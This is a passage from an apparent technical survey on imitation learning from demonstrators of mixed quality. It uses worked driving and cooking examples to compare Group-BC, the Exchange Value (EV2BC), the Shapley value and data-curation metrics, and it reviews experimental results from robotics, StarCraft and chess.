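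The weights also vary from state to state, so the clone mostly copies bad demonstrators in states where they supply most of the data. Suppose that reckless drivers make up a quarter of all drivers but 90 per cent of the recorded steps in the middle of a junction after the light has turned red. A careful driver caught there clears the junction at once with probability 0.95, and a reckless one with probability 0.30. The clone does so with probability $0.1 \times 0.95 + 0.9 \times 0.30 = 0.365$, much closer to the reckless drivers. By copying one reckless action, the clone can enter a region where most of its data come from reckless drivers, which makes the next reckless action more likely. This problem differs from compounding error because the demonstrators did visit these states, but most of the visits were by reckless drivers.

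With continuous actions and the squared-error loss, the clone averages the demonstrators' actions. If half of the drivers steer 10 degrees left to pass an obstacle and the other half steer 10 degrees right, the clone drives straight at it. A network can avoid this by predicting a distribution over actions with several peaks. When Mandlekar and colleagues replaced such a distribution with a single predicted action, the success rate on a two-armed task with demonstrations from all six people fell by 58 per cent of its previous value.

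### Ten junctions

The average looks harmless when only a minority drives badly, but a short calculation shows how much it can distort whole journeys. Suppose each journey passes ten junctions at which the driver ought to yield. Careful drivers, 75 per cent of the total, yield with probability 0.99 each time. The other 25 per cent are reckless and yield with probability 0.20. Both kinds visit the junctions equally often, and nothing in the state reveals which kind is driving. The clone then yields with probability

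$$0.75 \times 0.99 + 0.25 \times 0.20 = 0.7925.$$

For the drivers themselves, the share of journeys without a single failure to yield is

$$0.75 \times 0.99^{10} + 0.25 \times 0.20^{10} \approx 0.68.$$

For the clone it is $0.7925^{10} \approx 0.10$. The clone has no memory, so it acts like a newly drawn driver at every junction, and over ten junctions it will almost certainly act like a reckless one at least once.

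On average, though, the clone fails to yield as often as the drivers do, about 2.1 times per journey. The drivers' failures are concentrated in the reckless quarter of the journeys, while the clone's are scattered over nearly all of them. So whether the clone counts as worse than the drivers depends on the desirability score. They would score the same if it adds up incidents, but the clone would score far lower if it records only whether each journey was free of incidents.

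A clone that sees its own history can do better by inferring which kind of driver it has been so far. It yields at the first junction with probability 0.79, as before. If it yielded there, it yields at the second with probability 0.94, and after two yields the probability rises to 0.98. If it didn't yield at the first junction, it yields at the second with probability only 0.23. In the ideal case, the probabilities of successive yields multiply to exactly the drivers' 68 per cent. Memory makes the clone's driving consistent within a journey, but it still drives recklessly on about a quarter of its journeys.

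A memoryless policy had the same trouble with the pausing demonstrators of Lazzati and colleagues. With a pool of drivers, the trouble arises even if each driver acts only on the present scene, because a memoryless policy cannot use past actions to tell who is driving. Predicting several actions at once helps here too. A clone that picked its actions for five junctions at a time would complete about 51 per cent of its journeys without a fault.

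In practice, a clone with memory may fall well short of the ideal. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, built simulated robot tasks with scripted demonstrators that commit to a randomly drawn plan, as people tend to. They generated fresh demonstrations throughout training so the clones couldn't run short of data. On two tasks, memoryless clones that chose one action at a time almost always failed, while clones that committed to 25 actions at a time did well. When the script instead drew a new plan at every step, so that the past no longer revealed the plan, the gap shrank but did not disappear. Averaging over plans therefore seems to be part of the problem, and compounding error may be another.

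They then gave the clones the last 25 states as input. These clones predicted the demonstrators' actions more accurately, but in some cases they succeeded less often at the task. Park and Levine suggest two explanations. A clone with a larger input can more easily encounter one unlike any in training, or it may learn simply to repeat its previous action, which is usually a good prediction. A clone that did this at the junctions would keep repeating a wrong action after taking it once.

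The example is also too pessimistic in one respect, because real recordings often contain clues to the driver's type, such as a car's speed as it approaches the junction. A memoryless clone can use these clues to stay closer to one type if its own driving also produces them.

A simpler remedy is to take the most likely action every time. Since 0.7925 is more than one half, this clone always yields and completes every journey without a fault, which the careful drivers manage only 90 per cent of the time. If the proportions were reversed, with 75 per cent reckless drivers, the learned probability of yielding would be about 0.40. This clone would then never yield, while one that followed the learned probabilities would still yield at about two junctions in five. With these numbers, taking the most likely action switches from always yielding to never yielding when reckless drivers exceed 62 per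 cent of the data.

### When every agent is a copy

The distortion can be greater in a group, because in the recordings good demonstrators often make up for bad ones. Suppose drivers are paired at random for the whole journey, and the two cars in a pair meet at each of the ten junctions and collide only if neither yields. About 94 per cent of pairs include at least one careful driver, who nearly always prevents a collision. The other 6 per cent have two reckless drivers and cause 93 per cent of the collisions.

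When two copies of the memoryless clone drive instead, the probability that neither yields at a given junction is $0.2075^2$, or 4.3 per cent, the same as the average for the human pairs. But over ten junctions about 91 per cent of the human pairs avoid a collision, compared with 64 per cent of the clone pairs, because no clone pair contains a reliably careful driver. Copies with a memory of their own behaviour could recover the human rate, since each would settle into one type and usually at least one of the two would be careful.

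Taking the most likely action works less well here than it did for a single car. Two copies that always yield never collide, but they may wait for each other at the junction. In a symmetric game, identical copies that see mirror-image situations and never randomise will always make the same choice, so they can't take turns unless something in the state distinguishes them. Removing bad behaviour this way may therefore also remove the variation that lets the group coordinate.

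A test with copies also measures something different from a test with one clone among the original drivers. The careful majority would compensate for a single clone's mistakes most of the time, so its faults would barely affect the group's score.

### Clones of better and worse data

Experiments confirm that a clone's quality depends largely on the quality of its data. For *Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL through Standardised Baselines*, Formanek, Tilbury and colleagues (2024) trained clones on StarCraft recordings of three quality levels. The figures below are average returns at the end of training, over ten runs. A winning team gets about 20. In the 8m battle, eight marines face eight others.

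| Battle | Good data | Medium data | Poor data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8m | 14.94 | 10.65 | 5.35 |
| 2s3z | 18.18 | 13.14 | 6.42 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 15.67 | 10.92 | 7.33 |

The order is the same in all three battles. It also doesn't depend on when training stops. At their best points during training, the 8m clones reached 19.60, 11.32 and 5.59. A simple offline reinforcement learning method reached 19.10 on the medium recordings of 8m, so those recordings contained enough information for much better play. On the poor recordings, that method did no better than cloning.

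These results compare whole datasets of different quality, whereas a filter has to deal with good and bad demonstrators in the same dataset. A 2021 experiment by Mandlekar and colleagues comes closer to this mixed case. They ranked their six operators as two "better", two "okay" and two "worse", and trained clones on each group's 100 demonstrations and on pairs of groups. In the Can task the arm moves a drink can into a bin, and in the harder Square task it fits a square nut onto a rod. The table gives success rates in per cent for a clone without memory and for one with a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier steps.

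| Demonstrations | Can, no memory | Can, memory | Square, no memory | Square, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 56.7 | 92.0 | 22.0 | 39.3 |
| Okay | 72.0 | 95.3 | 27.3 | 45.3 |
| Better | 83.3 | 99.3 | 58.7 | 66.0 |
| Worse and okay | 74.7 | 98.7 | 28.7 | 55.3 |
| Worse and better | 76.0 | 100.0 | 46.7 | 73.3 |
| Okay and better | 90.7 | 100.0 | 56.7 | 74.0 |

Adding the worse operators' demonstrations to the better operators' lowered the memoryless clone's success by 7 points on Can and 12 on Square, so a filter that removed them would have helped in this case. Success with the combined data was a little above the midpoint between the two groups' separate results, roughly what one would expect from an average policy trained on twice as much data.

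The same filter would have hurt the clone with memory. Adding the worse operators raised its success on Square from 66.0 to 73.3 per cent, almost as much as adding the okay operators did. Memory may have let the network keep the operators' styles apart, as in the junction example, and so benefit from the extra data. Data quality still mattered, since the same method reached 84.0 per cent on Square with 200 demonstrations from a single experienced operator. These results also go against Park and Levine's finding that history can hurt, though Mandlekar and colleagues had one task, hanging a tool on a frame, on which the clone with memory did worse when it learned from object positions instead of camera images. Whether memory helps apparently depends on the task and the network.

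In a further test, one operator recorded two demonstrations from each of 100 starting positions, one putting the can in the bin and the other deliberately throwing it outside. The memoryless clone's reported success rate was 64 per cent, about what one would expect if it copied successes and failures equally often. Such a clone would really succeed half the time, but Mandlekar and colleagues evaluated each clone 40 times during training, with 50 rollouts each time, and reported the best result. Under that procedure, it would score about 65 per cent.

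A clone can also do much worse than the average of its data. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, created six artificial demonstrators by mixing actions from a fully trained policy with actions from an early, much weaker version of it. The fully trained policy supplied half the examples in one dataset and only a tenth in the other. The tasks were to make simulated bodies run, walk or swim.

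| Task | Average of half-good data | Its clone | Average of tenth-good data | Its clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,016 | 1,342 | 1,816 | 1,473 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,989 | 2,318 | 5,222 | 3,754 |
| Swimmer | 191 | 21 | 71 | 28 |
| Walker2d | 3,097 | 308 | 1,063 | 437 |

The average quality of a dataset doesn't determine how well its clone performs. The clones of the worse data scored higher on all four tasks, although for Ant and Swimmer the difference is small compared with the variation between runs. A likely reason is that most of the worse data came from one policy, so the clone learned something close to a single gait. A clone of data split evenly between two policies has to blend two gaits, and a body that alternates between them may fall over even if either gait alone would keep it upright. Compounding error probably explains part of the shortfall, since each dataset had only 30,000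 examples.

Data quality also matters when researchers combine cloning with offline reinforcement learning. In *Expert or Not?*, Asadulaev, Karray and Takac (2025) tried 12 settings of the balance between the two. Shifting away from cloning improved results on weaker datasets, but on good datasets it made no difference or lowered them. They attribute offline reinforcement learning's advantage on mixed data to its ability to join useful segments from different trajectories, which averaging over demonstrators doesn't do.

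### When a clone beats its demonstrators

A serious argument for keeping everyone's data is that people make different mistakes, which a clone of many people can cancel out. At the junctions, the clone that took the most likely action drove better than even the careful drivers because it avoided both their occasional slips and the reckless minority's failures.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when this is possible. Suppose that all the demonstrators contribute equally in every state. If the clone draws its actions from the probabilities it has learned, its expected reward for a decision is the average of theirs, and an average can't exceed its largest member. Such a clone never beats the best demonstrator. To do so it must favour the more probable actions, which researchers usually arrange with a *temperature* $\tau$:

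$$\pi_\tau(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{BC}}(a \mid s)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b \pi_{\mathrm{BC}}(b \mid s)^{1/\tau}}.$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the learned probabilities unchanged, and a temperature near 0 makes the clone select the most likely action. At the junctions, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of yielding from 0.79 to 0.94, and the share of faultless journeys from 10 to 52 per cent. A low temperature works like a vote among the demonstrators, so the clone is less likely to copy mistakes that only a few of them make.

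To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained chess-playing networks on Lichess games between players below a certain rating. The networks learned to predict the next move from only the text of the game so far. At a temperature close to zero, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. This gain of several hundred points came from changing how the networks pick their moves and required no filtering.

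Most of the gain seems to have come from a small number of positions. For the network trained on players rated up to 1000, the low temperature raised the estimated probability of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. Weaker players often play reasonably until they blunder at a critical moment. If they blunder in different ways, the sound move is still the most common choice.

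The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. In common positions, these players' moves varied less than those of the weaker groups, which fits the explanation that a vote needs diverse errors to outperform the voters. Zhang and colleagues suggest that someone rated 1000 plays roughly like someone rated 1500 who also makes random errors, whereas random errors don't explain the gap between 1500 and 2000. Stronger players may largely make the same mistakes as each other.

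*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later tested the idea in a setting where the experimenters could control the errors. They invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places, gave each simulated expert a partly false version of it, and trained a language model on paragraphs that the experts "wrote". When each expert had only 20 per cent of the facts right, a model trained on 100 experts answered more than 80 per cent of the questions correctly at temperature 0, but at temperature 1 its accuracy stayed near that of a single expert. Because the experts' wrong answers were scattered, the correct answer could be the most common one without being the majority answer.

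Abreu and colleagues also studied experts whose errors are not independent, and here the weights $w_i(s)$ matter. Suppose one driver handles motorways well 95 per cent of the time and town streets 60 per cent of the time, and another driver has the opposite strengths. On a test with equal amounts of both, each scores 77.5 per cent. A clone trained on equal data from both drivers everywhere also scores 77.5 per cent. But if each driver supplies 90 per cent of the data for the roads they are good at, the clone scores $0.9 \times 95 + 0.1 \times 60 = 91.5$ per cent, even at temperature 1. For two experts $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues prove that a clone at temperature 1 can beat both only if

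$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[(r_a(s) - r_b(s))\,(w_a(s) - w_b(s))\big] > 0,$$

where $r_a(s)$ and $r_b(s)$ are their expected rewards in state $s$. On the whole, the better expert in a state must also supply more of its data. In their experiments, models trained on enough such specialists came close to perfect accuracy even when each specialist knew only 1 per cent of the facts.

There is weaker evidence that a model can combine knowledge from different experts to answer questions that none of them could. Trained on examples of how to link two facts, a model correctly linked facts known to different experts 34 per cent of the time, against about 20 per cent for a simple guessing strategy. Its accuracy rose above 60 per cent when it wrote out the intermediate step.

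### Slips, habits and rare states

Chess blunders and scattered factual errors are slips, which differ from person to person. Franzmeyer and colleagues study people who persistently lower their group's score, which suggests habits. A vote can remove a habit too, but only in states where the people who have it are outvoted. Reckless drivers supplied 90 per cent of the data from the middle of a red-light junction, so a low temperature would make the clone more like them there. The condition for two experts fails in such states for the same reason. Filtering can help most in these states, and wherever the clone has to act at temperature 1 because the group needs some randomness to coordinate.

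But filtering out the reckless drivers may leave the clone with almost no examples of what to do in the middle of a junction on red, because careful drivers rarely end up there. Pomerleau shifted his camera images to fill the same kind of gap. Weak demonstrators get into trouble on their own, and their recordings show at least some ways out of it. If most of them clear the junction quickly, a clone that strays there is better off with their data than extrapolating from other states, but extrapolating may be safer if they usually make matters worse.

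Mandlekar and colleagues saw an improvement when they added the worse operators' demonstrations. This fits the account but doesn't prove it, because the addition also doubled the amount of data. A researcher could separate the two explanations by adding equal numbers of demonstrations from people of different skill and checking which states the clone handles better.

In a group, bad demonstrators also affect which of the good demonstrators' skills are recorded. For example, a careful driver brakes early for a car about to run a red light, but this skill appears only in journeys that include someone who runs red lights. Deleting those journeys entirely would remove the careful driver's reaction along with the bad driving.

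## Selecting which demonstrators to imitate

A researcher can remove single steps, longer segments, whole recordings (such as journeys), or everything that a particular demonstrator did from a dataset. Removing smaller units wastes less data but requires a quality judgement for each one, whereas Franzmeyer and colleagues assume only one score per group and episode.

Robotics researchers have tried most of these units. Each of their recordings usually has one operator, so they can judge a recording without working out which member of a group was responsible for the result.

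### Steps, segments and whole recordings

The most fine-grained filters score individual steps. In *Quality over Quantity*, Lee, Min and colleagues (2026) estimate the *influence* of each recorded state-action pair, meaning how much training on it would improve the policy on a validation set of demonstrations. They score each pair by its largest influence on any single validation step instead of the sum over all steps, because a pick-and-place movement is a poor test of data about driving in a screw.

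A simple case shows what influence measures. Suppose the network predicts an action $W\phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ is its internal description of state $s$, and let $e$ be the recorded action minus the prediction. Jeong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation*, show that a small training step on a candidate example reduces the squared error on a target example $j$ in proportion to

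$$\langle \phi(s_j), \phi(s)\rangle \;\cdot\; \cos(e_j, e) \;\cdot\; \lVert e_j\rVert\,\lVert e\rVert.$$

A candidate example helps the policy in another state if the network represents the two states similarly and errs in the same direction on both. If a policy steers too far left at one junction, it benefits from a recording of a similar junction where the driver steered further right than the policy would have. The benefit also depends on the size of the errors, but Jeong and colleagues drop this factor and calculate the rest from a pretrained policy's predictions, without further training. They average the result over each recording and select whole recordings.

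In one of their tests, they chose from 4,500 recordings of other tasks. Adding the best 450 to a few recordings of the target tasks gave a success rate of 35.3 per cent, compared with 30.9 for a random 450 and 30.4 for all 4,500. The selection took about two minutes per task, while one method that estimates influence by training took more than eight hours. But all these methods need some demonstrations the researcher already knows are good, which Franzmeyer and colleagues don't have.

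Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues (2026), in *Good in Bad (GiB)*, divide each recording into subtasks, such as picking up a coffee pod and inserting it in the machine, and remove only the subtasks that look wrong. Their program finds recordings that agree with the majority, then measures how far each subtask departs from the usual pattern. Over four simulated tasks, the average success rate was 65 per cent with all the data, 71 per cent after removing every recording known to be bad, and 73 per cent after removing subtasks. The difference was larger on a real robot, which completed the whole task in 70 per cent of trials with the subtask filter and 45 per cent with the best filter for whole recordings.

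This method assumes that good demonstrations outnumber bad ones, and it can flag unusual behaviour as bad. In one recording, the deviation score peaked when the arm nudged a coffee pod upright, because few other recordings contained anything similar. Such a filter may therefore delete the rare recoveries that a clone needs.

Scoring segments of recordings doesn't necessarily help if the researcher still drops whole recordings. Bedi (2026), in *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help*, ranked recordings separately on each of four phases of a task and averaged the ranks. The fault was always in the lifting phase, so the only informative ranking got a quarter of the weight. This approach was not the best of the three methods tested on any of the three tasks. The success rates are weak evidence for the exact order of the methods, because one method's rate ranged from 0 to 100 per cent across five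 training runs on the same task.

Most other scores judge a recording as a whole, and many use only the actions. Bedi (2026), in *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, tested seven scores on a simulated pick-and-place task in which 40 per cent of the recordings had a deliberate defect. In one version the defects were subtle, such as shaky movements or an early end. In the other, the gripper opened and dropped the object while carrying it. The detection figures below give the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen recording without a defect above a randomly chosen one with a defect, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

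| Score | Detects subtle defects | Detects dropped objects | Success after filtering out drops (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers in the actions | 0.97 | 0.54 | 35.3 |
| Smoothness of movement | 0.48 | 0.24 | 27.3 |
| Distance to similar recordings, including states | 0.87 | 0.86 | 48.0 |
| Agreement with the average path | 0.53 | 0.76 | 37.3 |

The policy succeeded 36.0 per cent of the time without a filter and 62.7 per cent when trained only on recordings without defects. None of the scores based on actions alone reliably detected recordings in which the object was dropped, and the smoothness score even tended to rank the faulty recordings higher. Drops did more damage than the subtler defect, shaky movements, because shaky movements partly cancel out when a clone averages many recordings, while a drop is a consistent error at a particular point in the task. Bedi deliberately chose one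 kind of defect that shows in the actions and one that shows only in the states, so the failure to detect drops is partly a result of the test's design. It is more informative that even the best score recovered less than half of the lost success.

The same problem would arise at a junction. If a driver runs a red light smoothly and a careful driver brakes hard to avoid them, filtering by smoothness would remove the careful driver and keep the one who ran the light.

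Detecting faulty recordings also doesn't guarantee a good policy. In a follow-up, *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026), Bedi found that the score with the best detection figure, 0.80, led to a success rate of 13.3 per cent, while one with a figure of 0.64 led to 90.0 per cent. The test was unusual, though, because only 16 of the 80 recordings were sound and every filter kept 60, so at least 44 faulty recordings remained however good the score was. The result depended heavily on which faulty recordings remained, and the detection figure doesn't measure that. With fewer faulty recordings, better detection might lead to success more reliably.

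The follow-up also showed how easily a score can measure something irrelevant, in this case the length of the recordings. Five scores separated faulty recordings from sound ones perfectly, but the faulty ones ran for 500 steps and the sound ones for about 325. When Bedi cut all the recordings to the same length, the detection figures for those five scores fell to between 0.44 and 0.76.

Length also explains a score that seemed to measure smoothness. In *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026) ranked recordings by the total power in the frequencies of the arm's movement, reasoning that hesitant operators add high frequencies. Keeping the better half of the recordings raised the average success rate over eight settings from 58 to 74 per cent. In a study with five older adults who taught a robot to open a microwave, keeping the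 best 60 per cent raised the success rate from 15 to 38 per cent.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CuraEval*, then worked out what the score calculates. For a recording with $T$ positions $x(t)$ and frequency components $X(k)$, a standard identity gives

$$\sum_k \lVert X(k)\rVert^2 = T\sum_t \lVert x(t)\rVert^2 = T^2 \times \text{(mean of } \lVert x(t)\rVert^2).$$

The score would stay the same if the positions were put in random order, so it can't measure smoothness. Because the mean squared position varied little within a task, the score ranked the recordings almost exactly by length. The gains that Sojib and colleagues measured remain valid, but selecting recordings by length alone might have produced them too. Length works on Mandlekar and colleagues' recordings because the less skilled operators were slower. It would be useless in Overcooked, where good and bad players play for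 the same number of steps.

### Group-BC and its free riders

The simplest filter for group data uses the desirability scores already in the dataset. Group-BC keeps every collective trajectory that scores above a threshold and clones all the agents in it. It doesn't need to know the agents' identities or what each one contributed, but it also imitates any bad members of a high-scoring group.

Suppose four agents contribute A = 10, B = 4, C = 4 and D = 0, and a pair scores the sum of its members' contributions. Each of the six possible pairs plays once:

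| Pair | AB | AC | AD | BC | BD | CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 14 | 14 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

Group-BC keeps the top three pairs, which are AB, AC and AD. The clone then learns from D, although only A contributed to AD's success. Group-BC also discards the pair of B and C, who were both more useful than D.

The flaw mainly helps bad agents who have strong partners. If D had contributed −10 instead of 0, AD would have scored 0 and dropped out of the top three. In larger groups, even a harmful agent can go unnoticed. If contributions are independent and vary equally, each member of a group of $m$ accounts on average for only $1/m$ of the group's lead over the average. If a group scores 10 points above average, its members are on average 5 points better than usual in a pair, but only 1 point better in a group of ten.

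### The Exchange Value

To judge individuals, Franzmeyer and colleagues ask what would happen if one agent took another's place. An earlier workshop version of their work from 2023, *Who to imitate*, had already introduced this idea as the Exchange Value. For groups of a fixed size $m$, it is

$$\mathrm{EV}_i = \mathbb{E}_{j,\,C}\big[\,v(C\cup\{i\}) - v(C\cup\{j\})\,\big],$$

where $v$ is the score of a group, $j$ is a randomly chosen other agent, and $C$ is a random set of $m-1$ teammates that includes neither $i$ nor $j$. Averaging over all the possible swaps gives a simpler form: the mean score of the groups with agent $i$, minus the mean score of the groups without.

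Pairs with A average 12.67 and pairs without A average 5.33, so A's Exchange Value is 7.33. B and C each have a value of −0.67, and D has −6. B and C have negative values although they contribute 4 points each, because the other three agents contribute more on average. Exchange Values always sum to zero over the pool, so they rank agents against one another but don't show whether any of them are good, and even a pool of excellent drivers would have some with negative values.

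EV2BC clones only the agents whose Exchange Value exceeds a threshold $c$:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\mathrm{EV}_i > c]\sum_{(s,\,a^i)\in\mathcal{D}} \log \pi_\theta(a^i \mid s).$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Each pair supplies two agent records, for twelve in all. With a threshold of −1, EV2BC keeps the records of A, B and C from every pair, including those with D, so the clone can still learn how good agents react to a bad partner.

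| Filter | Records kept | Records from D | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Group-BC, top three pairs | 6 | 1 | 6.3 |
| Group-BC, top two pairs | 4 | 0 | 7.0 |
| EV2BC, threshold −1 | 9 | 0 | 6.0 |
| EV2BC, threshold 0 | 3 | 0 | 10.0 |

EV2BC with a threshold of −1 keeps nine records and Group-BC keeps six, but Group-BC has a slightly higher average contribution because A is in all three of its pairs. EV2BC's advantage here is that it can exclude D without losing much else. Group-BC can also exclude D by keeping only the top two pairs, but that leaves it with four records. With a much stricter threshold, EV2BC can also clone A alone. Group-BC can't do this at any threshold because A always has a partner.

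The two filters can also work together. In the StarCraft experiments, Franzmeyer and colleagues filtered the data by group score before selecting individual agents.

### Why not use the Shapley value?

Economists have a standard way of dividing a group's result among its members, the *Shapley value*. Imagine the $n$ agents joining a group one at a time in random order. An agent's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that agent joins:

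$$\mathrm{SV}_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\mathbb{E}_{|C|=k}\big[\,v(C\cup\{i\}) - v(C)\,\big],$$

where $C$ is a random set of $k$ other agents. Calculating it requires scores for groups of every size, from one agent to the whole pool. A two-player kitchen has no score for one cook or for fifty. The Exchange Value avoids the problem by replacing an agent instead of removing one, so the group size never changes.

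Franzmeyer and colleagues prove that the two values are linearly related if the Exchange Value covers all group sizes. Giving each size from 1 to $n-1$ equal weight, with a score of zero for an empty group, yields

$$\overline{\mathrm{EV}}_i = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(\mathrm{SV}_i - \frac{v(N)}{n}\right),$$

where $v(N)$ is the score of all the agents together. The Exchange Value is thus the Shapley value minus an equal share of the total, multiplied by a constant, and both rank the agents in the same order. In the four-agent example A's Shapley value is 10 and an equal share is $18/4 = 4.5$, so the formula gives $\tfrac{4}{3} \times 5.5 = 7.33$, as before.

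The relation doesn't always hold for a single group size. Suppose cook P makes 5 soups alone, while Q and R make none alone. P gets in the others' way, so P and either partner make only 1 soup together, while Q and R make 4. Among pairs, P has an Exchange Value of −3, the lowest of the three. P's Exchange Value averaged over groups of one and two is 1, and the others' are −0.5, so P also has the highest Shapley value. The fixed-size Exchange Value is the more useful guide for a clone that will always cook in pairs.

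### Estimating the values from few groups

Most possible groups never occur in real datasets. Two hundred drivers can form about 65 million groups of four, and a camera at a junction would record a tiny fraction of them. The obvious estimate for agent $i$ is the average score of the observed groups that include $i$ minus the average score of those that don't.

This estimate confuses an agent's skill with luck in partners. If agents meet at random, their contributions add up, and agent $i$ appears in $k$ groups of size $m$, then the share of the estimated difference that belongs to the agent is on average about

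$$\frac{k}{k+m-1}.$$

For groups of four, the share is 25 per cent after one episode and 77 per cent after ten. For groups of ten, it is 53 per cent after ten episodes. Chance events in the game would lower these figures.

The estimate also assumes that agents meet at random, and if they don't, recording more episodes of the same pairings doesn't help. Suppose the recordings contain only the pairs AD and BC, played many times. The estimate for both A and D is then $10 - 8 = 2$, and for both B and C it is −2. D gets half the credit for A's work and appears to be better than B. Online games that match players of similar skill would cause a milder form of this error, since good players would benefit from good partners.

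Franzmeyer and colleagues improve the estimates by clustering agents. They treat the members of a cluster as one agent, so that every episode with any of them counts towards a shared value, and look for the clusters that maximise the variance of the Exchange Values. Mixing good and bad agents in a cluster pulls its value towards zero, which lowers the variance. In the four-agent example with three clusters, the best clustering joins B and C, who really are alike, and gives a variance of 22.7, the same as without clustering. Joining C and D instead gives 19.1.

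The argument assumes that agents' contributions are additive. With few episodes, maximising the variance can also pick out chance differences, because agents who happened to have strong partners look alike. The method averages out this luck only if there are far fewer clusters than episodes.

Credit assignment is harder with anonymous data. If the dataset gives every agent a new identifier in every episode, each identifier appears in exactly one group. All members of that group then get the same estimate, which depends only on the group's score. Credit assignment is therefore degenerate, and EV2BC reduces to Group-BC.

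When the recordings are anonymous, Franzmeyer and colleagues cluster them by behaviour and treat each cluster as one agent. If some drivers always speed up at an amber light and others always brake, the two clusters appear in many groups, and the researcher can compare their scores. The quality of the comparison depends on how behaviour is described. Clustering by how hard people brake, for example, could put careful drivers who had to avoid a reckless one in the same cluster as people who brake for no reason.

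*Learning Strategy Representation for Imitation Learning in Multi-Agent Games* (Lei, Lee and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem in competitive games. Its network predicts a player's actions from the player's observations and a short list of numbers learned for each trajectory. The observations already reflect what the opponent did, so the numbers only need to capture how the player responds. Trajectories with similar numbers should come from similar strategies, and the method doesn't need identifiers.

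Lei and colleagues point out that EV2BC assumes cooperation. In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, every pair of players has the same total score, so every Exchange Value is zero if that total is used as the desirability score. They rate each strategy by how heavily players with similar strategies lost when they did lose, using results from only 5 per cent of the games. After filtering by this rating, a clone's score against its most difficult opponent in Texas Hold'em poker rose from −1.26 to 0.66.

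### How strict the threshold should be

Raising the threshold removes more bad behaviour but also removes useful examples. Xu and colleagues measured both effects when fitting a square nut onto a rod, using 300 recordings from Mandlekar and colleagues' six operators. A policy trained on all the recordings succeeded 79.7 per cent of the time. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, for policies trained on smaller selections.

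| Selected by | 25% kept | 50% kept | 75% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 62.5 | 70.7 | 76.3 |
| Shortest recordings | 63.0 | 76.5 | 80.4 |
| Estimated influence on success | 62.8 | 77.2 | 82.0 |
| Contribution to variety of paths | 41.7 | 68.5 | 77.0 |

Of the 75 recordings in the shortest quarter, 60 came from the most skilled operators and only three from the least skilled. Yet training on them worked no better than training on a random quarter, and much worse than training on the full dataset. The shortest half clearly beat a random half but still fell short of the full dataset. No selection did significantly better than the full dataset on any task, although the uncertainty is too large to rule out gains of several points from keeping 75 per cent of the recordings.

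Filtering may help more when the bad data are worse. All 300 of these recordings show successful attempts. Sojib and colleagues used recordings by 15 non-experts, which contain more trial and error, and found that keeping half the recordings raised success on one task from 31 to 86 per cent.

The best balance between the purity and quantity of the data varies with the task. When Sojib and colleagues removed faulty subtasks, success on the nut task peaked at a middle level of pruning, while success on an easier task was less sensitive to the amount pruned. Lei and colleagues' clones generally improved as the filter kept less data, down to 10 per cent, but commonly got worse at 5 per cent.

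Correcting faulty demonstrations instead of removing them can avoid the trade-off. *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (2026) deals with robot recordings that have the wrong written instruction attached. Removing the flagged recordings raised average success from 73.8 to 78.8 per cent, but replacing their instructions raised it to 90.0. Relabelling can't correct a demonstration of reckless driving, because the fault is in the driving itself.

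For EV2BC, a strict threshold has another drawback when the estimates are noisy. The agents with the highest estimates are disproportionately those who had good partners, so the selected agents are worse than their estimates suggest. A researcher with only a few episodes per agent therefore has reason to remove the clearly harmful agents and keep those with middling estimates.

### Where the assumptions can fail

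EV2BC gives each demonstrator one value, which makes sense only if they behave much the same in every episode. A driver who is careful by day and reckless at night gets an average of the two, so the filter either keeps the reckless nights or discards the careful days. Treating the two as separate demonstrators would solve the problem but would leave fewer episodes for each. Lei and colleagues assume only that a player's strategy stays the same within a single trajectory. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, go further and let skill vary from state to state, but they consider only agents acting alone.

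The definition of the Exchange Value doesn't require individual contributions to add up to the group's score, although the variance-maximising clustering does. When they don't add up, even a perfectly measured Exchange Value can mislead. Suppose two drivers always keep left in a narrow lane and two always keep right, and a pair scores 1 if both follow the same rule and 0 otherwise. All four Exchange Values are zero, so EV2BC can't distinguish the drivers. But a clone of the two who keep left would pass its own copy safely every time, while a clone of all four would do so only half the time. Group-BC doesn't help, because some successful pairs keep left and others keep right.

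A related problem is that the Exchange Value measures one agent among random partners, whereas a clone may have to play with copies of itself. A cook who only fetches onions may have a high value in a pool where nearly everyone else can do every job, because the partner can concentrate on cooking and serving. Two copies of that cook would fill the pot but never serve a soup. The danger is smaller when agents differ mostly in how careful or competent they are, as in the junction examples, than when they specialise.

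Finally, the selection can only be as good as the desirability score. In Tragedy of the Commons, an agent that takes almost nothing rates highly if the score is the size of the remaining pool, but poorly if it is the group's total consumption. A traffic score that counts only collisions favours a driver who waits at an empty junction for a minute. A score can also be accurate but too coarse. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes that some demonstrations can harm a policy even when every demonstration in the dataset succeeded, so a score that records only success would not identify them. If every group gets the same top score, all the Exchange Values are zero and EV2BC cannot tell the demonstrators apart.

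## Choosing the baselines and what each one tests

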